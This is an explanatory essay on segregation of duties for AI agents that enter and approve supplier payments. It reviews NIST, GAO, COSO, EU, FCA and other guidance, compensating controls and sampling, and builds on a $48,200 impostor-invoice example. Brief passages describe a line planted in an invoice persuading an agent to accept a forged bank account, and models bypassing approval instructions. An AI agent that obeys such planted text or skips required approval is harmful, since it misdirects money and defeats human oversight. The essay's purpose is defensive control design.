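Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. News reports and later accounts mainly blamed the operators, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters and engineers had designed a confusing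 control room. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that these drew attention away from everyone else's. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, whose crash in 2009 killed 228 people.

A supervisor in an accounts department who has 36 seconds for each payment is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, so an investigator will find her first. The manager who decided that 600 payments a day was reasonable does not appear in the log.

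Nguyen and colleagues describe a related condition, nominal responsibility, in which someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. They found it in only three passages of the papers they reviewed and in three of their interviews, so it is hard to tell from their data how common it is.

Holding a supervisor accountable may make her more careful, but this helps only if she can act on that care. If she cannot read what the agent read, delay a payment or get more time, she can protect herself only by rejecting everything or leaving the job, and punishing her will not prevent the next loss.

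### Could the agent itself be liable?

Other proposals attach liability to the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any effect. It suggests giving governments and outside parties ways to hold accountable either the agent or someone connected with it, such as a traceable owner. The proposal makes most sense for an agent on the open internet whose owner has disappeared. If such an agent held money, a victim could at least recover some of it.

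The idea achieves much less within one company. If the company sets aside $50,000 in the checking agent's name and takes $48,200 from it after the fraud, it has compensated itself with its own money. An outside insurer would be more useful, because it could refuse cover or charge more for it until the company required phone calls for new accounts. The higher premium would influence the company's managers, not the agent.

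Holding agents liable also requires a rule for what counts as one agent. If a court took the assets of a single agent identity, its operator could create another from the same template. Separate legal status could also help people avoid blame by shifting it to the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found that people already shift accountability onto AI systems. A law that made agents liable would have to keep their owners liable too, at least where the agent's assets did not cover the loss.

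### One owner or two?

A company that keeps responsibility with people still has to decide how many people should own the two agents. If one person owns both, that person alone must explain and bear the consequences of both entering and approving the payment, even if the agents run on different models. An owner who wants to steal therefore doesn't need to involve anyone else with something to lose.

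Two owners can supply two lines, but only if each has reasons and powers of their own.

| Who owns the agents | Lines of accountability | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both | One | The same person answers for entry and approval |
| Two people, under a manager who wants fast payment | One, or a weak second | The manager can press both owners |
| Two people with separate managers, each able to inspect and stop their own agent | Two | Either can halt the payment and would have to explain not doing so |
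| Two people on paper, but only the IT department can stop the agents | No effective line through the owners | Neither owner could have prevented the payment |

To inspect an agent, its owner needs to see its instructions, the documents it had and the changes other people have made to it. To stop it, the owner must be able to suspend it without asking the other owner or a shared manager, and the payment system must hold the agent's queued payments while the agent is off. The company can test this by asking the owner to stop the agent while a harmless test payment is waiting. If the owner has to call someone for access, or the payment goes through anyway, there is a problem with the second line.

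The two owners' reporting lines usually meet somewhere, often at the finance chief, just as a clerk's and a supervisor's do. Segregation of duties depends on whether the person at the top can get a payment through by giving orders to both owners, and whether either owner could refuse and report the order to someone outside the finance department, such as an audit committee.

Adding a second owner also creates a risk that each owner will assume the other's agent has confirmed the bank account. Nguyen and colleagues found that responsibility spread across roles and teams was a frequent theme in both the papers and the interviews. The company can reduce this risk by making one owner answerable for whether the company owes the money and the other for whether the account belongs to the supplier.

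Making a different person accountable for each agent does not make the agents' judgment independent. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, warned in CFO Upside's article that several agents may not provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities. Two conscientious owners can still lose the $48,200 if both their agents trust letterheads. But the second owner has a personal reason to look for this weakness beforehand by testing their agent with forged letters.

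### After the money has gone

Suppose the payments manager owned both agents when the $48,200 went to the impostor. She says she relied on the approval when asked about the entry, and that the checking agent found nothing wrong when asked about the approval. Both answers may be honest, but they mean she was relying on herself. If she also controls the agents' records, the finance director has to depend on her for any evidence against her.

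If the treasury manager owned the checking agent and reported to someone else, the finance director could compare the two managers' explanations. The payments manager would have to explain why her agent entered a bank account from an unverified letter, and the treasury manager why his agent approved it without a call to the supplier's old number. Each would have an interest in pointing out what the other left undone, which would make a careless or dishonest decision harder to hide.

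The finance director should then ask what each manager knew and could have changed. If the treasury manager had seen his agent accept forged letters in a test and left it running, he deserves to face consequences. If he had asked for a rule requiring phone calls and the finance director had refused because it would slow payments, the finance director is largely responsible. Someone else should therefore judge that part of the case.

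The approving agent's explanation can help investigators reconstruct what happened, especially if they test the explanation by rerunning the approval. They can also change the agent's instructions so that a letter no longer counts as proof. But the supplier, who delivered 100 units, will still be unpaid and will expect the company to send the $48,200 again.

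## Do current standards and regulators accept an agent as approver?

The main American standards on segregation of duties do not forbid companies from letting an agent approve payments, but they do not count an agent as a second person. They are written on the assumption that people hold the duties. Newer guidance on AI accepts that agents will process and even approve some transactions, as long as the company can show that they do so reliably. One European law requires two people to confirm certain decisions, but that requirement applies to biometric identification, not invoices.

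### Individuals, roles and accounts

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it to their systems, and other organisations can choose to. Control AC-5 covers separation of duties, and Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* lists it for systems with moderate or high security needs. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to define access authorisations that support the separation.

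The explanation that follows these requirements is looser. It refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", and a company could rely on the word "roles". If one agent holds the maker's role and another holds the checker's, the company has divided the functions among roles, regardless of who is behind the agents.

This reading is weak because the requirement itself refers only to individuals. According to the explanation, the control is also meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", and a clerk who directs both agents can steal the $48,200 without colluding with anybody.

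It makes more sense to apply AC-5 to the people who control the agents than to the agents themselves. The company has a good case that it meets AC-5 if the payments team runs the maker agent and treasury runs the checker agent, but not if one clerk runs both.

AC-5 is meant to stop people from abusing their access, not to catch honest mistakes. Two copies of one model, controlled by different people, could therefore satisfy it and still both accept the same forged letter. Passing an AC-5 assessment is little evidence that a checker catches errors.

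Accounts matter for the second requirement because, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, organisations enforce the separation partly through account management and access control, which are separate controls in the catalogue. An assessor may therefore start with a list of permissions, where agents under one orchestrator can look separate. However, NIST expects organisations to consider all their systems together, because violations can span several of them. That is a good reason to examine the orchestrator, although the control does not mention one.

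NIST adds that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. So an administrator who can replace the checker agent's credentials in the invoice example should not be able to edit the checker's logs.

NIST has a similar requirement in SP 800-171, its standard for contractors that handle sensitive federal information. CSF Tools' *03.01.04* shows that the earlier version required contractors to separate the duties of individuals to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. The current version contains the same two steps as AC-5 and states the purpose only in the accompanying explanation. A contractor that read only the requirement could document the duties and create two accounts without learning why the duties should be separate.

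GAO's 2025 standards, known as the Green Book, took effect with the 2026 fiscal year. Federal executive agencies must follow them, while state and local governments and non-profit organisations can choose to, according to AICPA & CIMA, two accounting bodies. The Green Book calls for key duties to be divided among different people so that no one individual controls all the key aspects of a transaction. Two agents directed by the same employee do not meet this requirement, even if each has its own account. Where dividing duties is impractical, the Green Book allows alternative controls.

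The Green Book also has a broader purpose than AC-5, since it covers errors as well as fraud. An agency that puts two copies of one model under different owners has a person on each side of the payment, but it still has to show that the second copy finds mistakes the first one makes.

An agency would not segregate duties by treating its approving agent as an automated control rather than a party, because an automated control is not a second person. If one employee controls everything else about the payment, the duties still rest with one person. GAO's preference for automated controls is also hard to extend to an agent, whose decisions can vary.

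### How far COSO lets an agent go

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Many companies base their internal controls on its 2013 framework. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which COSO published in February 2026, applies that framework to generative AI, including agents. The guidance is not binding by itself, but auditors may well use it as a benchmark.

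COSO's main rule on segregation is to separate "the ability to configure AI settings from the authority to approve or review outputs". It treats prompts, system prompts and connections to data sources as configuration, which should have a version history and documented approvals. A clerk who writes the checking agent's instructions has therefore configured that agent and should not approve its output.

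This rule is easy to apply when a person approves payments. If an agent approves them, the company could technically comply by denying approval permission to whoever configures the agent, but that person could still get a payment approved by editing the prompt. COSO does not discuss this case. To preserve the rule's purpose, the company would have to bar everyone on the maker's side from configuring the checker and require a second person's consent before treasury changes the checker's instructions. COSO recommends something close to this for automated transactions, with locked settings and "multi-party approval" for changes. It does not define "party", but it presumably means people.

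COSO also suggests keeping AI assistance separate from authoritative decisions in areas of significant impact. For the invoice, an agent could collect the order, delivery note and letter and recommend a decision, and a supervisor would decide whether to release the money. COSO says only that this separation "can protect" against undue reliance, so it is a suggestion rather than a minimum standard. COSO also doesn't set an amount above which a payment is significant, so a small company might set its threshold well below $48,200, while a large one might treat a payment of that size as routine.

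For other work, COSO accepts a good deal of autonomy. In one of its examples, an agent reconciles accounts and posts entries without review when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews the rest. For agents that run workflows, COSO suggests tracking the percentage of "auto-approved transactions within rules", which implies that software may approve some transactions. COSO also warns that these agents may route work in ways that violate segregation of duties.

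A confidence threshold would not have stopped the $48,200 payment. The quantity, price and supplier all match the order, so an agent could give the match a high confidence score even though the money goes to a thief. The company would have to define a changed bank account as a policy exception that is always sent to a person.

COSO states that companies still need the established controls on segregation of duties in ERP systems, the business software that many use for purchasing and payments, even though its guidance does not repeat them. Adopting COSO's rule on configuration therefore does not let a company drop an existing rule that stops one employee from entering and approving the same payment.

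### When does a company rely on its agent?

COSO wants companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence. How much evidence an output needs depends partly on whether management relies on it. Under COSO's working definition for financial reporting controls, management relies on an AI system's output when it uses that output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works.

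In COSO's example of relying on AI, a system matches accounting entries to documents, and management approves the posting based only on the system's output. In its example of not relying on AI, the system suggests matches, and a person repeats the matching for all the items or a sample of them and documents the review. The table applies this distinction to the company's 10,000 invoices.

| Who approves | What the person checks | Does the company rely on the agent? |
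|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Only the agent's summary | Yes |
| Agent | Nothing | Yes |
| Supervisor | The evidence for every payment | No |
| Supervisor | The evidence for 60 payments | No, going by COSO's example |

The first two rows get the same answer, although only one of the payments has a human approver. This is sensible, because a supervisor who reads only "new account confirmed" and clicks a button has added her name to the agent's decision. Under COSO's distinction, human approval counts only if the person does some checking.

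When a company relies on AI output, COSO expects it to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version. It should also be able to explain how it chose any sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked. If the company doesn't rely on the output, it can keep less evidence.

The approach in the last row of the table has a weakness, because any payment outside the sample goes out on the agent's decision alone. If 500 of the 10,000 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them. That may be enough to show that the agent makes mistakes, but the chance that the sample includes the $48,200 invoice is only 0.6%. A company could use COSO's example to justify lighter evidence for a process in which agents effectively decide more than 99% of payments. It would be safer to treat the payments outside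 the sample as cases of reliance.

COSO also expects the definition of a control failure to change. Because AI outputs are probabilistic, it suggests that companies may set acceptable levels for several kinds of error instead of using a single pass or fail. This works better for ordinary mistakes, which a company can weigh against the cost of more checking, than for fraud, where an impostor can keep trying until one attempt gets through.

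### A law that requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly requires human approvers for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as faces with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

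This requirement leaves little room for an agent as approver. Neither the system that proposes the match nor a second AI system that agrees with it would count as one of the two required people. The word "separately" also means that the checks must be somewhat independent, since a colleague who merely countersigns the first person's decision has not separately verified anything. The requirement that the verifiers have authority would also suit payment checkers.

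The rule is narrow, however. It does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock a phone. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception could matter a lot because these are some of the settings where remote identification is most likely.

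The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Paying a supplier's invoice is not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so Article 14(5) neither forbids nor authorizes an approving agent. Other laws, contracts and bank rules may still require a person. The article is more useful as a model for a company's own policy. A policy that requires "two approvals" allows both to come from agents, so a company that wants to prevent this can require two natural persons to check the payment separately.

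### What financial regulators expect

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026. The examples draw on its supervision of firms and on tests that firms ran with its AI Lab. *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the 20 case studies are illustrative and add nothing to firms' existing requirements.

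The FCA wants firms to define clearly when a person oversees an AI system and what triggers escalation to someone more senior. But it also warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk, according to another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Firms can rely too heavily on review and feel safe while the underlying problems remain, or let it become a box-ticking exercise. This fits the evidence that many people who approve agents' actions let bad ones through.

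Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that the FCA is likely to expect more of firms as their AI systems gain autonomy, and that a firm may judge a system with little autonomy and a lot of human involvement to be relatively low risk. An agent that releases payments would then need stronger controls than one that prepares them for a supervisor. The firm would also have to explain who oversees the agent from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use.

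The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A manager who lets an agent approve payments may therefore have to justify that choice. The FCA repeated the message in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

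National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms lacked formal processes to "test, challenge, and approve AI use cases". This finding concerns a firm's one-time decision to introduce an AI system, not the approval of each payment. One firm in the FCA's examples set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses. Such a panel could stop a firm from giving one agent both roles, but it would not review individual payments such as the $48,200 invoice.

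The FCA also discusses dependence on a single model, which it treats as a matter of operational resilience. It wants firms to keep working if a supplier's model fails or changes. A firm could meet that expectation by keeping a second model in reserve for outages. The two models would then never review the same payment, so the second would not catch the first one's mistakes.

The FCA may say more about approval in its planned framework for agents in finance, which will cover their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Delegated authority could include who may approve what, but independence is not among the four topics. According to The Paypers, firms will also have to report significant AI failures and near-misses. If an agent approves a large fraudulent payment and a person stops it in time, that might count as a near-miss, and such reports could show how often approving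 agents fail.

Most agents in British finance do not currently seem to be approvers. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. They used them mostly to support decisions that people made and executed. The results describe only the firms that took part, but they may help explain why regulators have written so little about agents that approve other agents' work.

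FINRA takes a similar position for US brokerage firms. Its 2026 oversight report lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee agents and how to track and restrict what they do. The report is guidance. It adds no new rules and does not ban agents from acting without human approval.

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance from January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance when a person must approve an agent's action, for instance before the agent does something that cannot be undone. This would usually include a transfer to a thief's account. The framework also warns that people who approve agents' actions can become less careful, and advises organisations to check that their oversight still works.

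### Copies of one model

None of AC-5, COSO's guidance or Lewis Silkin's summary of the FCA's findings addresses whether two copies of one model count as separate parties. A company that wants one copy to check another's work therefore has to argue from more general wording.

COSO comes closest, in a passage on "multi-model validation", which it describes as comparing outputs across independent AI models or against a benchmark program that follows fixed rules. A copy of the maker does not fit that description, since it runs on the same model. But COSO does not define "independent", so a company could claim to follow the guidance by using two successive versions of one developer's model, or two developers' models whose errors are strongly correlated. The measured results for different models suggest that either pair would often miss the same errors.

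COSO lists multi-model validation as one of five approaches, alongside human review, performance testing, continuous monitoring and validation by an outside party. The right combination depends on the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the AI system and any other controls in place. The guidance does not suggest that a second model's agreement is enough on its own for a large payment to a new account.

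Auditors have not settled the question publicly. The American accounting and internal audit institutes both have seats on COSO's board, and a managing director at the audit firm EY co-wrote the guidance, although the views he expresses there are his own. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend auditing the orchestration layer, but that audit would not show how often the agents make the same mistakes. The clearest objection to agents that share a model came from ctoadvisor, a technology commentary with no authority over what an auditor accepts.

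An auditor can still use COSO's rules on evidence to examine whether the duties are segregated. If the company relies on the checking agent, it has to document the model version, which the auditor can compare with the maker agent's. If the two match, the auditor can ask for the results of a test in which both agents reviewed the same forged account changes. A company that has tested the agents only separately could not say how many forgeries got past both.

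## Which compensating controls work when the roles cannot be separated?

If a company cannot show that its maker and checker are separate parties, it needs a compensating control, one that reduces the risk left by the missing control. Small organisations have long relied on compensating controls because an office with only one bookkeeper has nobody else to share the work.

### What small offices do instead

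GAO expects federal managers to design alternative controls when they cannot segregate duties "because of limited personnel or other factors". Managers should first look for a control that prevents bad payments. In the rare cases where they cannot put one in place, they should strengthen the controls that find bad payments afterwards and run those controls sooner.

A village with one clerk clearly has limited personnel. It is less clear that "other factors" would cover a large company that replaced a supervisor with an agent to save money. That company could still pay a second person, so it should have to make a stronger case.

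The Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments with very few employees, strongly advises against letting one person both process and authorise payments. If a government cannot avoid this, the guide recommends that someone else review the payments and give a second authorisation for large electronic transfers. It also suggests that the governing body approve payments before they go out, and that a reviewer get bank statements directly from the bank.

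In *Internal Controls for a Small Unit of Government*, a memo to North Carolina local governments, Boyle (2025) divides the work for an office with one accounting employee. The finance officer approves the order, matches it to the goods and the invoice, and signs the check. The mayor or a board member then reviews the documents, adds a second signature and mails the check, so someone outside the office takes part while the payment can still be stopped.

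Boyle expects board members to spot unfamiliar suppliers and transactions because they know the community. They would be less help with the $48,200 invoice, where the supplier is familiar and only its bank account has changed.

According to *Municipal and school audits released by the New York State Comptroller* (2023), the town of Homer neither segregated duties nor used compensating controls for its non-payroll payments. The town made $79,806 in duplicate payments, which the auditors attributed to inadequate oversight.

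Guidance differs on how well other controls can substitute for segregation. Boyle writes that an effective system of internal control is impossible without proper segregation, but still recommends alternatives. COSO, in its framework's advice for smaller entities, calls segregation a means of reducing risk and "not an end in itself". COSO's view is more useful for agents because it focuses a company on which risk remains and how to reduce it. In practice, both recommend review by another person, as does the Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?*, which calls for "at least two sets of eyes" and a record that the second review took place.

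### How precise must the control be?

Auditors of American listed companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the financial statements.

Suppose a company makes 200 payments a day averaging $5,000, or about $30 million a month. Its finance chief compares monthly spending with the budget and investigates differences above 2%, or $600,000. The stolen $48,200 is 0.16% of the total, too small to trigger an investigation. A tighter limit would not help, because the company had budgeted $48,200 for this supplier and the books show that it spent that amount.

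GAO says a control is more precise when it works at a finer level of detail, operates regularly and promptly, and relates directly to the process in question. The budget review happens monthly, looks at totals and doesn't check bank accounts. A call to the supplier before each payment to a new account does well on all three criteria.

The PCAOB's test is lenient for this company. If its auditor considers only misstatements above $1 million material, a control that misses every theft of $48,200 could still pass, so the company has to decide for itself how much it can afford to lose.

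Under the standard, the severity of a weakness depends on what could go wrong, so a year without known losses does not excuse a weak control. Severity also depends on the volume of transactions exposed. If agents let the company make ten times as many payments, the same weakness becomes more serious even if the error rate stays the same.

For a pair of agents that do not count as separate parties, a compensating control has to meet four conditions:

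- Someone outside the agents' common control performs it. If the clerk who directs both agents also directs the reviewer, he can still complete and conceal the payment alone.
- It uses evidence that the agents did not produce. The maker's note that the account is confirmed cannot show that the maker confirmed it properly.
- It happens early enough to limit the loss.
- It is sensitive enough to find the errors that matter, which here include one payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

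### Review by someone the clerk does not direct

Small governments often look outside for a reviewer. The Washington State Auditor suggests an elected official, a hired accountant or a neighbouring government that trades oversight services. A small company could ask a director or its outside accountant. The reviewer may use an agent to help, but an agent that runs on the same model as the checker may well make the same mistake of trusting the letterhead.

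What the reviewer does matters as much as who they are. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they usually provide. From weakest to strongest, they are asking about the control, watching it, inspecting documents, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough. Calling the supplier's old number to verify the account performs the control again, so it usually provides stronger evidence than asking the checking agent whether it verified the account.

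Boyle recommends that all employees take annual vacations while a colleague does their work, since people are less likely to commit fraud if they know that someone else could take over at any time. A clerk who operates two agents can defeat this control by leaving them running on his instructions while he is away. Whoever covers for him should take over the agents, read their instructions and process some payments without them.

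The company can also test the reviewer. The Washington State Auditor suggests having an auditor pose as a customer who pays cash and does not ask for a receipt, to see whether the cashier records the money. For payments, the company can attach a forged notice of a new account to a test payment that will never reach the bank. A reviewer who catches all of 59 such forgeries probably catches more than 95% of similar ones, since a reviewer who catches 95% would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time.

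A review after payment may come when the money is already gone. The review can also become a formality, especially when agents make more payments than a person can examine.

### How many payments must the reviewer sample?

Most reviewers check only a sample. If a share p of payments is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one wrong payment with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of payments are wrong, a reviewer has to sample 598 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment (ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6). At six minutes each, the review takes about 60 hours.

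The formula assumes a very large number of payments. If the agents work every day, they make 1,400 payments a week, seven of them wrong. A sample of 487 from that week is enough, but that is still more than a third of the payments.

Both numbers also hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognises half of them must sample 1,197 payments for the same chance of finding an error. A copy of the maker's model that recognises only one in ten, roughly the best rate in Tsui's test of uncorrected errors, must sample 5,990.

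A clean sample can be falsely reassuring. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 598 payments, the true error rate is probably below 0.5%. For this company, that could still mean up to $5,000 a day in wrong payments, or $1.8 million a year.

Random sampling works for frequent errors because finding any one of them reveals the problem, but a thief may need only one payment. If the company makes 73,000 payments a year and the reviewer samples 598, the sample has a 0.8% chance of including the $48,200 invoice. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking 95% of all payments.

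The reviewer can do much better by choosing payments according to risk. Suppose 20 of the week's 1,400 payments go to accounts that changed in the past month. Checking all 20 takes two hours and is certain to include the $48,200 payment. A dishonest clerk who knows the rule could wait until the new account is more than a month old, so the reviewer should also check some payments at random. Similarly, the PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them.

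Random checks can also deter fraud that they would probably miss. In the earlier example, an auditor had a 5% chance of catching the clerk, and the fraud became unprofitable once his total risk of being caught passed 13.8%. Randomly checking about 9% of payments, or 130 a week, would raise his risk to that level, provided the reviewer recognises the fraud and the clerk knows about the checks. The impostor who forged the letter faces little chance of punishment, so the checks would not deter him in the same way.

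Sampling is most useful just after someone changes an agent. In one of COSO's examples, a company changes the threshold for automatic posting and then takes a sample to confirm that the agent is still accurate. If a new instruction raised the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, a sample of 59 payments would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. The reviewer could check 59 of the first day's 200 payments, before the fault had affected thousands of payments.

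### What a delay costs

The amount at risk between reviews is the number of payments a day, times the error rate, times the average amount, times the number of days between reviews. For this company,

200 × 0.005 × $5,000 = $5,000 a day

On average, about $5,000 in wrong payments builds up before a daily review and about $35,000 before a weekly one, but a single payment of $48,200 exceeds both amounts.

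More frequent review reduces the loss by less than these figures suggest. If the errors are unrelated, a daily reviewer finds the same seven errors in a week as a weekly reviewer, but sooner, which improves the chance of getting the money back. The saving is larger when the errors have a common cause. If an agent has started paying some invoices twice, correcting the agent after one day instead of seven prevents six more days of duplicates. GAO therefore judges controls of this kind by both how soon someone finds the problem and how soon they correct it.

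Agents can undo the benefit of daily review by working faster. At 2,000 payments a day, the same error rate puts $50,000 at risk between daily reviews. Bringing that back to $5,000 would require a review every 2.4 hours, day and night. COSO warns that automation can spread errors as easily as efficiency, and advises companies choosing controls to consider how fast harm could spread.

The company can also limit how much the agents can spend. The Washington State Auditor suggests paying suppliers from a clearing account, a separate bank account that holds only the money needed for authorised payments. If a faulty or hijacked agent can draw only on that account, the loss cannot exceed the balance. This limit would not stop the $48,200 theft, because the company would have funded the account to pay that invoice.

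A better option is to hold the payment until after the review. This matters most for wire transfers, which Boyle considers particularly risky because they can reach almost anywhere in the world immediately. Ordinary bookkeeping errors are easier to correct later. In another of COSO's examples, an AI system failed to record a monthly expense after a supplier switched to quarterly bills. Staff found the omission at the end of the month and corrected the books, which took extra time but did not require recovering stolen money.

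A hold works only if someone reviews the payment before the hold ends. If software releases payments automatically after 24 hours, a fraudulent payment will go out when the reviewer is too busy to check it in time. The hold should last until someone outside the agents' control lifts it, and neither agent should be able to shorten it by marking an invoice urgent. Holding every payment would annoy suppliers and could incur late fees, so a company will probably want to hold only the riskiest ones.

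### Comparing the books with outside records

The company can also reconcile its books with outside records. The choice of record decides which errors the comparison can find.

| What happened | Company's books | Bank statement | Supplier's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor received the $48,200 | $48,200 paid | $48,200 paid | $48,200 still owed |
| The agent paid the invoice twice | $96,400 paid | $96,400 paid | $48,200 in credit |
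| The agent sent $48,200 to a thief and did not record it | Nothing | $48,200 paid | Nothing |
| A fake supplier billed for goods it never sent | $48,200 paid | $48,200 paid | Missing or forged |

Comparing total payments with the bank statement exposes only the third case. In the first case, both records show the right amount leaving on the right day, so the reconciliation balances even though the supplier never received the money. To catch this, the reviewer would also have to check the account number against the supplier's details from before the change.

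The supplier's statement exposes the first two cases because the supplier wants its money and has no reason to record a payment it did not receive. However, the statement may arrive a month after the theft, and an accomplice in the supplier's accounts department could falsify it. The fourth case requires a different kind of evidence, which is why COSO advises smaller entities to count physical assets. If the company cannot find 100 units or any sign that it used them, the invoice was probably false.

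Outside evidence must reach the reviewer without passing through the agents. If the clerk's agent downloads the bank statement and passes on a summary, the reviewer is relying on the agent again. Reynolds, in *A Practical Guide to Internal Controls*, recommends that a board member or internal auditor regularly examine a small government's bank statements and the images of its checks. Boyle adds that the bank should report unusual transactions to someone who does not routinely make the deposits. The reviewer should use the supplier's old contact details to request its statement, because the impostor would provide one showing that the invoice had been paid.

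Some bank services are less independent of the company than they appear. With Positive Pay, a bank compares the checks it receives with a list of checks the company issued. This catches checks that a thief has altered or printed. But if the company's agents prepare the list, it will include any check they issued to the wrong party, and the bank will pay it.

COSO also recommends that companies using AI to reconcile accounts redo the work by hand periodically. This can reveal an agent that has learned to explain differences away, but only in the accounts and periods that the person redoing the work chooses.

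### Exception reports and records

An exception report lists transactions that meet some test for being unusual. The Washington State Auditor gives the example of entries made outside working hours, which might reveal an employee hiding something. That test is useless for agents that work all night, because the report would list thousands of ordinary payments. A company needs tests that still separate unusual payments from routine ones, such as a changed bank account, two suppliers with the same account, or a supplier whose address matches an employee's.

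Such a report can find only the patterns someone thought to include, and a maker who knows the limits can stay below them. COSO also warns of thresholds that rise gradually until too much goes through automatically. A manager tired of a long list may raise the limit from $25,000 to $50,000, which would remove the $48,200 payment from the list. Someone other than the operator should therefore approve changes to the tests. The payment system should produce the report directly from its own data, because an agent that decides which of its payments are unusual can leave out its own mistakes.

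COSO suggests tracking how many exceptions are waiting and how long staff take to clear them. A sudden improvement in either measure is worth investigating. If the average time to clear an exception falls from six minutes to 20 seconds, the reviewers have probably stopped opening the files.

Finally, the company can keep records that neither the agents nor their operator can alter. COSO recommends full audit trails for entries that software posts without supervision, and a recorded reason whenever someone overrides a control.

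Such records help deter the clerk because he cannot remove the evidence afterwards. They preserve false notes as well as true ones, so the payment and telephone systems still have to supply their own records.

### Choosing a combination

No single control covers both purposes of segregation of duties, so a company has to combine several whose gaps do not coincide.

| Control | What it does best | Gap it leaves |
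|---|---|---|
| Independent review after payment | Finds errors and fraud if the reviewer checks the evidence again | The money may be unrecoverable |
| Random sampling | Finds frequent errors and can deter employees | Usually misses a single fraud |
| Bank reconciliation | Finds payments missing from the books | Misses the right amount sent to the wrong account |
| Supplier reconciliation | Finds misdirected and duplicate payments | Misses fake suppliers and may come too late |
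| Delayed release | Gives a reviewer time to stop errors and fraud | Stops nothing on its own |
| Exception report | Directs attention to known kinds of error and fraud | Misses new schemes and amounts below the limit |
| Unalterable records | Deter concealment and help investigators | Do not stop a payment |

A company where one clerk operates both agents should start with the 20 payments a week that go to recently changed accounts. The payment system can hold each one until a director or outside accountant calls the supplier on its old number and releases the money. This control meets all four conditions and takes two hours a week, at six minutes a payment. It restores separation of duties for the riskiest 1.4% of the company's payments, because each of them then requires two people.

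The other 1,380 payments still depend on the clerk and his agents. Checking a random 130 each week would take another 13 hours, and monthly statements from the largest suppliers would reveal many of the duplicates. If the company cannot spare that time, it can lower the balance in the clearing account or have the agents make fewer payments between reviews.

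## Can fixed rules replace the approver's judgment?

Fixed rules can replace an approver's judgment when approving a payment depends on whether records match, such as whether the company ordered and received what it is paying for. They cannot show whether the company needed the goods or agreed a fair price. If one clerk operates both agents, rules can take over much of the checking on the 1,380 weekly payments that do not go to a director or outside accountant, as long as the clerk cannot change the rules.

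### Why a rule differs from a second agent

Unlike an agent, an application control always gives the same result for the same input. A rule that blocks payments above $50,000 blocks a $50,001 payment every time.

Persuasive text does not affect the result either. A line planted in the invoice may convince an agent that the new account is genuine, but it does not change the number of units in the warehouse's records. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing found that models often let dangerous computer operations through despite instructions to seek approval. Rules and restrictions outside the model stopped most of these operations but also blocked some legitimate work.

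An Oracle blog post describes a prototype built on this principle. The software fixes the scope of the user's request at the start, then checks whether each action belongs to the task and whether company policy allows it. If a user asks to see a sales report, the agent can read the report but cannot delete it, even if the user has permission to. Nothing the agent reads can widen the task or create an exception. The post gives no measurements, and turning a request such as "pay the overdue invoices" into an exact scope may itself take some judgment.

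Text can still affect a rule indirectly if an agent fills in the fields. Suppose the planted line leads the agent to enter 100 units received when the warehouse counted 96. The rule's comparison will work as designed but use the wrong number. The rule should therefore take the delivery figure directly from the warehouse's system.

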